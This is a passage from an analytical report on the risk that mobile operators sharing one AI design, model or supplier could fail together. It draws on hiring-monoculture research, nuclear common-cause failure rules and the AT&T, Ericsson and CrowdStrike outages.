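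That ceiling is of little use to a telecom regulator, because the proof assumes that no applicant has negative value, whereas an outage is a loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that once losses are possible, a shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

The hiring effect does not carry over directly to mobile networks, since operators are not competing for one applicant. But operators face a similar gap between private and collective interest. Each one considers the outages it avoids by adopting a good reference architecture, but has little reason to consider the harm to the country if its network can no longer back up the others.

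### From one algorithm to shared ingredients

Few operators will run exactly the same AI, so a more practical concern is whether shared ingredients are enough to make different systems fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models that make decisions about people. Its concern was that every employer might reject the same applicant because they had all bought similar software.

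They measured how often all the models in a group failed the same person and divided that by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% of people by chance. If both fail 4%, the ratio is 4.

In their main experiment on data, Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. The models that shared records failed together more often, with some exceptions, but the two groups had almost identical ordinary error rates. An operator that tested only its own model's accuracy would therefore not see that the model had become more likely to fail alongside its rivals' models.

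The results for foundation models were less clear. The researchers built image classifiers for two tasks, some from scratch and some from a shared foundation model, CLIP. To their surprise, the classifiers built from scratch failed together most. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up the quirks of one small set of photographs. Among models built on a shared foundation model, joint failures were most common in both image and text tests when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer.

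This complicates the case against common models, because two operators that adapt one broad model might fail together less often than two that train separate models on small, similar sets of network data. The evidence comes from small classification tasks with 2022 models, though, and researchers have since measured shared errors in much larger models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, warns that AI systems may create new and unpredictable risks as they interact with social and technical infrastructure. It also describes how trouble in one sector can hold back another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. A shared AI fault could make this kind of problem worse by disabling the sectors that normally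 help each other recover. The report adds that there is little concrete evidence on which protective measures work for AI.

UK financial authorities have warned about financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that each firm may choose a supplier sensibly and still have no way to see how many others chose the same one.

Some industry practices reduce the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that each large supplier runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another supplier. A backup helps when a hosted service goes down, because software can detect the outage and switch over. It helps much less when the main model gives a confident wrong answer, because nothing triggers the switch.

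### When agreement confirms nothing

Many designs for AI agents guard against confident wrong answers by having one agent check another's work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains why this check can fail without anyone noticing. Agents built on the same foundation model, or on models with similar training, tend to have the same blind spots. If they all miss a problem, an engineer takes their agreement as confirmation.

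Suppose 1% of proposed changes to a network are harmful, and three agents review every change. Each agent approves 10% of the harmful changes and all of the safe ones.

If the agents make independent mistakes, all three approve a harmful change only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and about one approved change in 100,000 is harmful. If they make identical mistakes, about one in 1,000 is harmful, the same as with a single reviewer. The approval records would look nearly the same in both cases.

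If the same model ran all three agents in Cassava Technologies' rollback design, the agent responsible for reversing a change might also overlook a pattern of lost calls that the recommending agent failed to foresee. The SK Telecom-led consortium's consent check avoids this problem because it uses no AI. Gradient Institute recommends such rule-based checks, along with human review and AI reviewers with different training.

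*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the institute's longer study, distinguishes this failure from conformity bias, in which agents that talk to each other reinforce one another's errors. An operator can reduce conformity bias by having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. This does not help when agents share a blind spot, because each would reach the same wrong answer alone.

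The institute says its concern was largely theoretical when the study by Reid and colleagues came out in mid-2025. The study covers only agents inside one organisation, but the same reasoning applies between companies. An engineer who doubts an AI diagnosis might check it with a rival operator. If the rival's system runs on the same model and gives the same diagnosis, the agreement will reassure the engineer for no good reason.

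### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the critics overstate their case. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring, so he knows the opposing argument well. The new paper is also mainly about hiring, and several of its replies depend on how a job market works.

Critics fear that a shared hiring algorithm will lock some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs determines how many people go without one. If 90 firms each hire a different person from the same 100 applicants, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though the choice of algorithm affects who those ten are.

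Mobile networks have no such fixed number. One network does not stay up because another has gone down, so anything from none to all four can fail in the same month. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit to their reply. They give the example of film awards, where nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. They accept that a common ranking would probably exclude more people in that setting. They leave other fields, including medicine and criminal justice, to later work.

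They expect competition to help even in the awards case, because viewers would lose interest in a ceremony that repeated the last one. An operator could likewise win customers by staying up when its rivals fail. But if such failures happen only once in several decades, the chance to win those customers is unlikely to outweigh the monthly savings from a shared blueprint.

Some of their other points apply better to critical infrastructure. They argue that separate algorithms rarely make independent errors, because developers use overlapping data. A country with four different AI systems may therefore get much less protection than the four-operator example suggests for independent failures. They also note that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. A telecom regulator could similarly examine one blueprint more thoroughly than four,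 if it had access and enough skilled staff.

Hedden and Raghavan find one objection to monoculture fairly persuasive. If everyone follows the same advice and always picks whatever looks best so far, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another try. They prove that, over a long enough period, groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the best option. This qualifies the benefit to operators of having many users on one design. Twenty-five operators running the same energy-saving method would learn a great deal about its faults without learning whether another method would have been safer.

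#### Combining many algorithms into one

As a remedy, they propose an ensemble, a single system that combines the answers of many algorithms. They simulated a job market with 1,000 applicants and compared three arrangements. In the first, all firms used the same imperfect estimate of each applicant. In the second, each firm had its own estimate. In the third, the ensemble, all firms used the average of those separate estimates. Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate estimates did nearly as well, and firms sharing the single estimate did worst.

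Averaging the algorithms works better because their separate errors partly cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that firms could easily build a system that does this, since somebody would have to collect all the data and maintain all the algorithms. They also measured the average quality of the people hired, while a regulator of critical infrastructure has to worry about the worst month.

An ensemble does not remove the common cause of failure, because the software that combines the models' answers is also shared. Suppose four operators used an ensemble so accurate that the models never caused an outage, but a bug or bad update in the combining software disabled it in one month out of 10,000. Each operator's monthly risk would fall from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of losing all four networks together would be 10,000 times higher than with independent systems that each had a 1% risk, because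 every failure would hit all four.

Each operator could run its own combining software to avoid this. The operators would also need to choose different models, or all four ensembles could be wrong about the same unusual event. Doing both would bring back most of the cost that sharing was supposed to save.

### How bad would a joint outage have to be?

A shared system that is much more reliable may be worth having even if its rare failures hit everyone. The four-operator example can show when it is. In the extreme case, sharing cuts each operator's monthly risk from 1% to 0.2%, but every failure takes down all four networks. A one-operator outage counts as 1 unit of harm.

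With separate systems, the expected harm is about 4 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.04 a month. With the shared system, it is 0.002 times the harm of losing all four networks. Sharing therefore lowers the expected harm unless losing all four is more than about 0.04 ÷ 0.002 = 20 times as bad as losing one. If the harms added up, losing all four would be only 4 times as bad as losing one.

The break-even point changes with the quality of the blueprint and with the common-cause share. If sharing divides each operator's risk by *r* and leaves a common-cause share of *β*, the break-even for *n* operators is about:

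*n*(*r* − 1 + *β*) / *β*

| Effect on each operator's risk | Break-even at a 10% common-cause share | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut to a half | 44 | 12 | 8 |
| Cut to a fifth | 164 | 36 | 20 |
| Cut to a tenth | 364 | 76 | 40 |

The formula ignores the small chance that separate faults coincide. A blueprint that does not improve reliability is not worth adopting if a joint outage does more harm than four single ones. A blueprint that greatly improves reliability and has few common causes of failure is worth adopting unless a joint outage would be catastrophic.

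#### Why the harm may not simply add up

A joint outage removes the fallbacks that people have when a single network fails, such as borrowing a phone or, if the operators have arranged it, roaming onto a rival network. For emergency calls, the harm can rise steeply. If three people are present at an accident, and each is equally likely to be a customer of any of the four operators, the chance that one network's failure leaves none of them able to call for help is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 64. If all four networks are down, it is certain that none of them can call. The joint outage is 64 times as bad by this measure, well above the break-even of 20. With two people present, it is 16 times as bad, just below break-even. Where phones can make emergency calls over any working network, a single outage need not block any of these calls, so almost all the harm comes from losing every network at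 once.

For other uses, the ratio of harm from losing every network to harm from losing one is much lower. Geer and colleagues suggest that risk in critical infrastructure grows faster than the number of computers, drawing on the rule that a communication network's value rises with the square of its number of users. But applied to outages, that rule implies that harm grows more slowly than the number of networks lost. Losing one of four equal networks removes 7/16 of all possible connections, because its customers can't reach anyone and no one can reach them. Losing all four is therefore only about 2.3 times as bad. The displaced customers can also overload the remaining networks, which makes a single outage more harmful and lowers the ratio further.

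The answer depends on how much weight a country gives to emergencies compared with ordinary calls. If the ratio is 64 for emergencies and 2.3 for everything else, sharing becomes the worse choice once emergencies account for about 29% of the harm from a single outage. Joint outages may also last longer, because the engineers who repair networks and power lines need phones too. Nobody has good figures for these weights, so the break-even point is more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making it.

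Operators cannot be expected to settle it either. In this example, each operator cuts its own risk to a fifth by adopting the shared system, whatever the others do, so it has a good reason to join even if the joint outage would be 64 times as bad for the public. Kleinberg and Raghavan found the same kind of trap in hiring, but the loss here could be much larger.

The claimed improvement would also be hard to check. To be about 95% confident that a system's monthly risk of an outage is below 1%, an operator would need to see 300 months, or 25 years, without one. With four independent systems that have the same risk, the operator could collect that evidence in just over six years, because each system adds its own record. With four networks that always fail together, it would still take 25 years, because their records are all the same.

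#### Two blueprints instead of one

The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed works surprisingly well in this example. Suppose two operators use one blueprint and two use another. Both blueprints cut the monthly risk to 0.2%. Operators that share a blueprint always fail together, but the two blueprints fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that all four fail in a month | Expected monthly harm if outages simply add up | Expected monthly harm for the three-person emergency |
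|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate systems | 1 in 100 million | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Two blueprints | 1 in 250,000 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| One blueprint | 1 in 500 | 0.008 | 0.128 |

Two blueprints do as well as one when total harm is the sum of the individual harms, and better than either alternative in the emergency case. But a second blueprint costs money to build, and each would have fewer users to find its faults. The advantage would also shrink quickly if both relied on the same foundation model or software library.

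## The case for common interfaces with different implementations

Having two blueprints protects a country only if operators can realistically use either one. The third position is meant to keep that choice open. Operators would agree on interfaces, safety requirements and tests, but could use different suppliers, models and methods.

For example, an AI application might switch off quiet mobile cells at night to save electricity. The industry would agree on the message that turns a cell off, the minimum coverage to maintain and the tests every product must pass. One operator could then use a neural network and another a set of written rules, and either could change products without replacing its base stations.

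A common interface makes variety possible, but operators still have to choose different products. So far, few have done so in the radio network.

### How many suppliers operators really use

Open RAN is the telecom industry's main attempt at this approach. The O-RAN Alliance formed in 2018 to make networks "more intelligent, open, virtualized and interoperable", according to Microwave Journal's *Open RAN Is Stabilizing*. Gajjar and colleagues also list a diversified supply chain among the reasons for the design. Open RAN's best-known interface, Open Fronthaul, connects a radio to the baseband equipment that processes its signal. In principle, an operator can buy the two from different companies.

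In spring 2026, Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel asked 50 large operators what they had deployed (*Open Network Index*, 2026). An operator can appear in more than one row.

| Type of Open RAN in use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One established supplier | 4% | 16% | 24% |
| One newer supplier | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Several suppliers | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The 8% in the bottom row is just four companies. Dell, a partner in the survey, sells equipment for open networks, so it had little reason to understate their progress.

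Sales figures show even less variety. Five suppliers (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) took 97% of worldwide radio network revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to an update from the research firm Dell'Oro in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). An operator that avoids the two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, is left with three of these suppliers. If four operators each bought from one of those three, at least two would share a supplier.

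Dell'Oro now expects networks with several suppliers to make up less than 5% of the market by 2030, down from its earlier forecast of 5–10% (Tomás, 2026, *Dell’Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand*). The firm's analyst Stefan Pongratz describes Open RAN as increasingly a story of "interface standardization rather than supplier diversification" (ISE Magazine, 2026, *Open RAN Shifts Toward Interface Standardization as Multi-Vendor RAN Remains Subdued*). Suppliers are more hopeful. Fierce Network's *Despite 2025 turbulence, open RAN poised for a 2026 surge* gives the example of Airspan, a smaller American company that will supply radios across Rakuten Mobile's network in Japan.

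Buying from several suppliers may do little to protect an operator. If its radios come from one company and its basebands from another, every call needs both, so a fault in either product stops the call. A second supplier helps only if its product does the same job as the first supplier's somewhere else, such as in another region or on a rival network. Four operators that all bought basebands from one company could fail together, even if their radios came from different companies.

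The same caution applies to the mobile core, the central software that recognises phones and routes their traffic. Attwood and colleagues found that 73% of operators with a standalone 5G core, which works without 4G equipment, used more than one supplier, up from 54% a year earlier. But the number of suppliers isn't evidence that any two of them do the same job. Operators have also been too optimistic about their plans. In 2024, 41% expected to use more than three suppliers in this core by 2027, and none did in the 2026 survey.

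Open RAN from a single supplier still has some value, because the operator can add other suppliers later. Replacing radios on thousands of masts takes too long to help during an outage, but an operator might replace a RAN controller application within hours if it had already tested an alternative. Operators also expect to run much of their AI on the controllers. In the same survey, 72% named the near-real-time controller as a place for AI, and 58% named the slower controller or the management software around it. Common interfaces may therefore increase variety in AI more than they have in radios.

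### When identical software helps

Variety is not the right defence against every threat. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that the usual view of software monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is oversimplified and misleading. Its argument grew out of a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to require virtually the same software on all new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divides attacks into three types.

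| Type of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical software | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps, because experts can design one safe setup | Lock every machine to that setup |
| Technology | Design or programming errors | Harms, because every copy has the same error | Vary the internal layout of each copy automatically |
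| Trust | Machines that trust their neighbours too much | Helps somewhat, because there are fewer different ways in | Give each machine only the access it needs |

Variety can make the third type worse, and helps only if the different kinds of machine are isolated from each other. Suppose a network has two kinds of machine, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a way into each kind. If the machines trust each other, one way in is enough, so the chance of losing the whole network is 19%, compared with 10% if there were only one kind. If the two kinds are isolated, the attacker has to break into both, and the chance falls to 1%.

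Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the common software and add automatic variation to it. Two of the three defences in the table need no diversity, and the other doesn't need a second supplier. Network monitoring can also slow an attack that spreads between identical machines. Birman and Schneider thought configuration attacks were probably the most common, but the workshop had no data on this.

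Their advice is less useful for mobile networks. Automatically varying a program's code usually works by making an attacked program crash before the attacker can control it. On an office computer, a crash is better than a takeover, but a crash of the software that controls base stations could itself cause an outage. The workshop report acknowledges that the method doesn't help systems that must stay available. Varying the code also doesn't correct an AI model's mistakes.

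### How nuclear regulators plan for a shared fault

Nuclear engineers have a more developed way to decide where a plant needs different implementations. They use it for the digital controls that monitor a reactor and start protective actions such as shutting it down. Several identical sets of these controls often run the same software, so one error could disable them all.

The NRC asks plant owners to assume that such an error causes a shared failure and to work out whether the plant would survive it, rather than to prove that the error is unlikely. It calls this a diversity and defence-in-depth assessment. Defence in depth means having successive layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the staff proposal known as SECY-22-0076, explains that there is too little experience to estimate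 the probability of such an error with confidence.

NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance for staff who review these assessments, covers the following steps:

1. **Decide how much the system matters.** A system that shuts down the reactor needs a full assessment, while a control room chiller needs a less rigorous one. If two systems are connected, the owner assesses both by the standard for the more important one.
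2. **Find what the copies share.** This includes software, requirements, power supplies, networks and maintenance tools.
3. **Assume that the shared software fails everywhere.** It may do nothing when the plant needs it, or act when it should not.
4. **Take each accident in turn.** For each one in the plant's safety analysis, the owner assumes that the software fails to act at the same time. A wrongful action counts as the start of an accident, with no other accident added.
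5. **Ask what still copes.** The answer may be an existing system, a new one or a human operator. It can do a different job from the failed system, but the owner must show that it is unlikely to fail from the same cause.
6. **Compare the result with a limit.** When the shared failure coincides with an event that engineers expect during a plant's life, any radiation release must stay within 10% of the guideline dose. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline dose.

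The fourth step prevents the common mistake of checking a backup only under ordinary conditions. The guidance also warns that a partial response can be worse than none. If only some equipment starts but a display shows that all of it has, operators may take longer to notice the problem.

Owners can avoid much of this work if testing rules out a hidden error. But the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is feasible only for simple devices. An AI model that reads 20 measurements, each with 100 possible levels, has 10⁴⁰ possible input combinations, not counting the different orders in which they could occur.

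#### What the 2023 decision changed

The NRC's 1993 policy required a different means of protection whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. In May 2023, the agency's commissioners approved an expanded version of the staff's proposal to revise it. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new policy, which lets an owner use a risk analysis to show that other measures are enough or that the failure adds little risk. An owner that can show neither must still provide a different means of protection.

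This gives owners more flexibility, but they still can't assume any probability of failure they like. According to Dorman, the staff could not approve an argument that good design made a shared failure improbable in a highly important system. Instead, the staff expected owners to use a deliberately pessimistic probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the plant's risk.

The staff wanted to keep a firm requirement for separate displays and manual controls in the main control room, and turned down the industry's request to apply risk analysis to it. The commissioners relaxed the requirement in the final policy, under which an owner may propose another approach if the plant is just as safe.

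The method is a disciplined way of reasoning, and the NRC documents contain no count of accidents it has prevented. The risk is also still difficult to estimate. Liu and Ma, who studied the reliability of digital controls for the NRC at Idaho National Laboratory, still list common-cause failures among the main challenges. This difficulty is a good reason to start by assuming failure, especially with AI models, with which operators have even less experience.

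### The same steps for an AI that switches off cells

Suppose all four mobile operators in a country use the same AI application to save electricity by switching off quiet cells. The application could switch off cells that people need for emergency calls, so it should not be classed as unimportant, even though little harm follows if it saves too little electricity. Similarly, the NRC would not put a reactor system in its lowest category if the system's failure could start an accident.

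The operators would first list what their copies share, such as the model, the traffic measurements and the service that sends updates. They would then assume that every copy fails at once and go through a list of difficult events. A mobile operator has no official list of accidents like a nuclear plant's, so it would have to write one. Part of it might look like this:

| Event | Assumed failure | Likely effect | What could still cope |
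|---|---|---|---|
| Morning traffic returns | The application stops and leaves cells off | The remaining cells become overloaded | A timer in each base station that turns cells back on |
| A crowd fills a stadium | The application doesn't wake nearby cells | People cannot connect | A local rule that wakes a cell when its neighbours are busy |
| A storm cuts the link to the controller | No command to wake cells can arrive | Some areas lose coverage | A base station that turns its cells on when it loses contact |
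| An ordinary weekday | The application switches off busy cells | Calls drop across the country | A limit in the base station that blocks unsafe commands |

All four networks run the same application, so a rival network doesn't count as a fallback here. An operator doing the assessment alone could easily miss this.

The operators would also need a numerical limit, like the NRC's limit on radiation dose, because without one any fallback can seem good enough. For example, they might require that emergency calls still connect in 99% of the area the network normally covers.

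Traffic steering needs a separate assessment. An application that moves phones between cells might send too many to one cell and leave its neighbours almost empty. As a simple fallback, phones could return to the cell with the strongest signal. This would probably spread the traffic less evenly than a working AI, but it wouldn't depend on the failed model.

### Three fallbacks

An operator could fall back on a second AI model, a controller with fixed rules or a saved configuration that worked before. The comparison below applies the NRC's tests for backup systems to a mobile network, and is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

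| Question | Second AI model | Fixed rules | Saved configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the same cause disable it? | Quite possibly, if both models learned from similar data | Less likely, unless it relies on the same faulty measurements | Unlikely, if each base station stores its own copy |
| Can it adapt to changing traffic? | Yes | Only in ways that engineers planned for | No |
| Can engineers test it thoroughly? | No | Mostly, if there are few rules | Yes, for known conditions |
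| What does it cost in normal service? | A second product to train and maintain | Some upkeep as the network changes | Very little |

A second AI model is the most attractive option for performance but the least convincing for safety, because even a model from another supplier may share the first one's blind spots. Experiments on independently written software also give reason to doubt that separate teams make different mistakes. As with an ensemble, the program that chooses between the two models can also fail.

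Fixed rules are easier to check than AI models because engineers can read them and predict what they will do. For example, a rule might keep every cell on between 6 a.m. and midnight and wake sleeping cells at any hour if a neighbouring cell becomes busy. The network would use more electricity than it would with a good AI model. The rule should run inside the base station, because a rule on the same controller as the AI would stop working if the controller failed.

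A saved configuration is the simplest fallback, but the "last known good" version can be unsuitable. If the AI fails at 7 a.m. and the operator restores the settings from 3 a.m., many cells will stay off just as people wake up. A slow fault may also have corrupted the latest saved version before anyone noticed. For an AI that switches cells off to save energy, a fixed configuration with every cell on is a safer fallback.

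During a power cut, however, turning on every cell in a base station can shorten emergency coverage. Suppose a station has a 12 kWh battery and uses 3 kW with every cell on, or 2 kW with some off. The battery would last four hours with every cell on and six with some off. The NRC warns that some equipment has more than one safe state, and a base station clearly does.

For this application, the best choice is probably a combination. Each base station would turn its cells on if it lost contact with the controller, and simple rules would then manage traffic and battery power. A second AI model could restore some of the lost efficiency later, but the operator shouldn't rely on it to keep emergency calls working.

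The operator also needs a way to know when to switch. The NRC mentions a watchdog timer, a device that puts equipment into a safe state, as one possible safeguard. A typical timer would catch an AI that stopped responding, but not one that sent wrong commands on time. A permanent limit in the base station works better against wrong commands, because it blocks a dangerous command without anyone deciding that the AI has failed. Common interfaces let the base station apply the same limit to commands from any supplier's product.

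### Objections to keeping systems different

#### Two systems cost more

*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) argues that one system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert people. (Bruce Schneier, a security writer, is not Fred Schneider of the Air Force workshop.) Schneier accepts that a second system wouldn't double the cost, but thinks two systems are little better than one, because diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties or more.

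A simple calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose one well-run system fails in 0.1% of months, and dividing the same staff between two systems makes each fail in 1% of months. If they fail independently, both are down in 0.01% of months, a tenth as often as the single system. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, both are down in about 0.11% of months, slightly more often than the single system.

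This argument is strong against running two complete AI products with too few staff, but weaker against a short set of rules in each base station, because the rules need less expertise and are less likely to share the main system's faults. A country can also have different systems without any operator maintaining more than one, for example if two operators choose one product and two choose another.

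#### More interfaces give attackers more to work on

Gajjar and colleagues point out that Open RAN's open interfaces and third-party applications give attackers more possible targets. Birman and Schneider argue that a successful standard is itself a kind of monoculture, because attackers have a good reason to study anything so widely used.

An operator can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by giving each application only the access it needs and keeping the fallback off the controller's network. Open RAN from a single supplier, the most common kind in the survey by Attwood and colleagues, may be the worst trade-off because the operator takes on the exposure of an open interface without the protection of a second supplier.

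#### Fallbacks decay when nobody uses them

A backup can break without anyone noticing. Engineers may add new cells and forget to include them in its rules, or an update may change a measurement the rules depend on. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that something like this disables the backup. If the operator tests and repairs it every month, it will be out of action about 1% of the time. With yearly tests, the figure is about 11%.

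The NRC expects regular checks for this reason. It also treats ordinary systems in continuous use more leniently than those on standby, because the owner of a standby system must show it will work when needed. A mobile operator could follow the same logic by running the fixed rules all the time in a few areas, or across the network on one quiet night each month. The main drawback would be some extra electricity use. Engineers also need practice if the plan relies on them to take over by hand.

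#### A fault in the common standard survives every change of supplier

The third position deliberately keeps the standard common, so a fault in the standard can affect every implementation. This is the hardest objection to answer. In the electricity industry, a fault in one standard has already affected equipment from many manufacturers. The NRC lists identical requirements among the conditions that can make separate systems fail together, and the Air Force workshop found no way for varied software to protect against a badly designed interface.

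Suppose the standard requires base stations to wake a sleeping cell when its neighbour's average load over 15 minutes exceeds 80%. A crowd leaving a stadium could overload the neighbour in five minutes. Every supplier's product would react too late but still pass a test based on the same rule.

Operators can limit the damage by standardising less. The standard could define the message that wakes a cell and require that people can still connect, but let each supplier decide when to send the message. Test organisers could check that people can still connect in unfamiliar situations, and change those situations regularly so that suppliers can't design for one known test.

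The fallback should also use different information than the main system does. In the stadium example, a base station could count failed connection attempts, which would rise within seconds even if the 15-minute average still looked normal. But this works only if the standard lets a base station wake a cell without a command.

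## What past infrastructure failures show about shared designs

Operators shared designs long before they used AI, and some of those designs failed in many places at once. Official inquiries and the companies' own reports explain several of these failures in enough detail to test the three positions well. These cases are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because most investigations are of spectacular ones.

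### Three faults in shared software

#### AT&T, January 1990

In mid-December 1989, the American phone company AT&T updated the software in all its long-distance switches, the computers that route calls between cities. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, put their number at 114. AT&T wanted the update to improve reliability by letting a switch reach a backup signalling network faster when the main one had trouble.

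The failure came on 15 January. AT&T (1990) described it in a technical statement:

1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and the switches connected to it noted that it was out of service.
2. The New York switch then began sending calls again. The connected switches took the first call as a sign that it was back, and started to update their records.
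3. A flaw in the new software left the processor doing this job vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data and it had to restart.
4. A duplicate processor took over. Another closely spaced pair of calls knocked it out too, which cut the whole switch off from the signalling network.
5. The same thing then happened at other switches across the country.

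About half of AT&T's long-distance calls failed to connect for much of that afternoon and night, according to Sims. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on press reports, puts the total at more than 50 million blocked calls in nine hours. Heavy traffic did not cause the failure, since AT&T had fewer calls than on a normal Monday.

The engineers first tried their standard procedures, which did not work. They eventually stabilized the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, which reduced the flow of messages to the failing processors. The next day they restored the previous program to the switches, then reproduced the flaw in a laboratory and corrected it.

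The duplicate processor was a backup that failed because it had the same design as the original. The fault was in the code for handling another switch's recovery, which ran only when something had already gone wrong. Blueprints for AI agents add a lot of such code, including rollback agents and kill-switches. Operators therefore need to test how these safeguards behave when many of them act together.

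#### Ericsson, December 2018

AT&T's fault stayed inside one company, but in 2018 a fault in Ericsson software hit operators in several countries within minutes. The operators all used this software to track phones as they move and to manage their data connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the problem to an expired certificate in two versions of the software. A certificate is a digital credential that one program uses to prove its identity to another, and it expires on a set date.

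The expiry date triggered the failures. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the UK regulator's inquiry, gives the time of expiry as 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the Japanese operator detected its failure at 1:39 p.m., which was 4:39 a.m. in London. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators in 11 countries had the same problem at the same time.

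In Britain, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other brands that use its network. In Japan, SoftBank lost its 4G service nationwide for nearly four and a half hours. The company had Ericsson switches in both Tokyo and Osaka, but the distance between the sites gave no protection because all the switches failed. Phones that lost 4G then crowded onto SoftBank's 3G network, making it hard to use as well.

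SoftBank recovered by reinstalling an older version of the software on every switch. O2 and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a working fix. O2 then restored service gradually so returning traffic would not overload the network.

Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps to protect its network. O2's tests were not designed to find an error like this, and nobody had told the company that the certificate was written permanently into the code. A careful buyer therefore could not have seen the danger. Ofcom now asks operators how they manage certificates and expects them to get specific assurances from their suppliers.

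A second supplier could have kept some customers connected. A different version of Ericsson's own software might have done the same, since the company found the fault in only two versions. Running two versions of one supplier's software is much cheaper than buying from two suppliers, but it protects only against faults that the versions don't share.

This case applies quite directly to AI. The NGMN Alliance wants every AI agent to prove its identity, and certificates are a common way to do that. If a blueprint came with certificates that all expired on the same day, agents at every operator using it could lose access at the same time. A hosted AI service creates a similar risk when the supplier sets a date for retiring an old model.

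#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. The main program, called a sensor, looks for signs of an attack. To respond to new threats without a full software update, CrowdStrike sends the sensor small files that describe new patterns to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows. One part of the product defined a pattern type with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless for months because the early files accepted anything in the 21st field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, and the computer crashed.

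Several checks had missed the error because none of them tested the condition that triggered it. The program that validated new files also assumed 21 values, and all 12 automated test cases allowed any value in the last field. Four earlier files of the same type had worked, which gave CrowdStrike more confidence in the process.

The file was available for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that it crashed more than eight million devices in that time. It did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so organisations that used a mixture of systems still had some working computers.

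Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the recovery rate among those that did was probably lower.

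### Did the common design speed up the repair?

Supporters of shared designs argue that one fix can work for everyone who uses them. The software cases support this for finding and stopping a fault, but less for getting systems running again.

| Case | Time to find a fix or stop the fault | Time to restore service | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | About 9 hours | About 9 hours | Engineers had never seen the problem before |
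| SoftBank | Under 4.5 hours | Under 4.5 hours | Replacing the software on every switch |
| O2 | About 12 hours | Almost 23 hours | Finding a fix, then restoring service gradually |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | About 10 days | Recovering computers that had already crashed |

AT&T's engineers had to understand only one flaw, and the same older program worked in every switch. CrowdStrike could stop the damage everywhere by withdrawing one file. If each customer had written its own software, a single team could not have done either.

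But a shared fault also means all the customers need the supplier's help on the same day. O2 depended on Ericsson's technical support while operators in other countries were dealing with the same failure. Ofcom attributes the 12-hour search for a fix to the fault's unusual cause. SoftBank's outage had the same cause but ended much sooner, perhaps partly because SoftBank could return to older software more easily.

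SoftBank restored service by going back to an older version of the software. AT&T also went back to its previous program, but only after its engineers had stabilized the network by other means. A blueprint for AI could therefore require each operator to keep its previous model, along with the settings and data formats it needs, and to practise switching back. Switching back works only if the older model is free of the fault, which it might not be if both models learned from the same incomplete data.

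### Would a staged rollout have limited the spread?

A staged rollout would almost certainly have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty file made computers crash soon after they received it. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than eight million.

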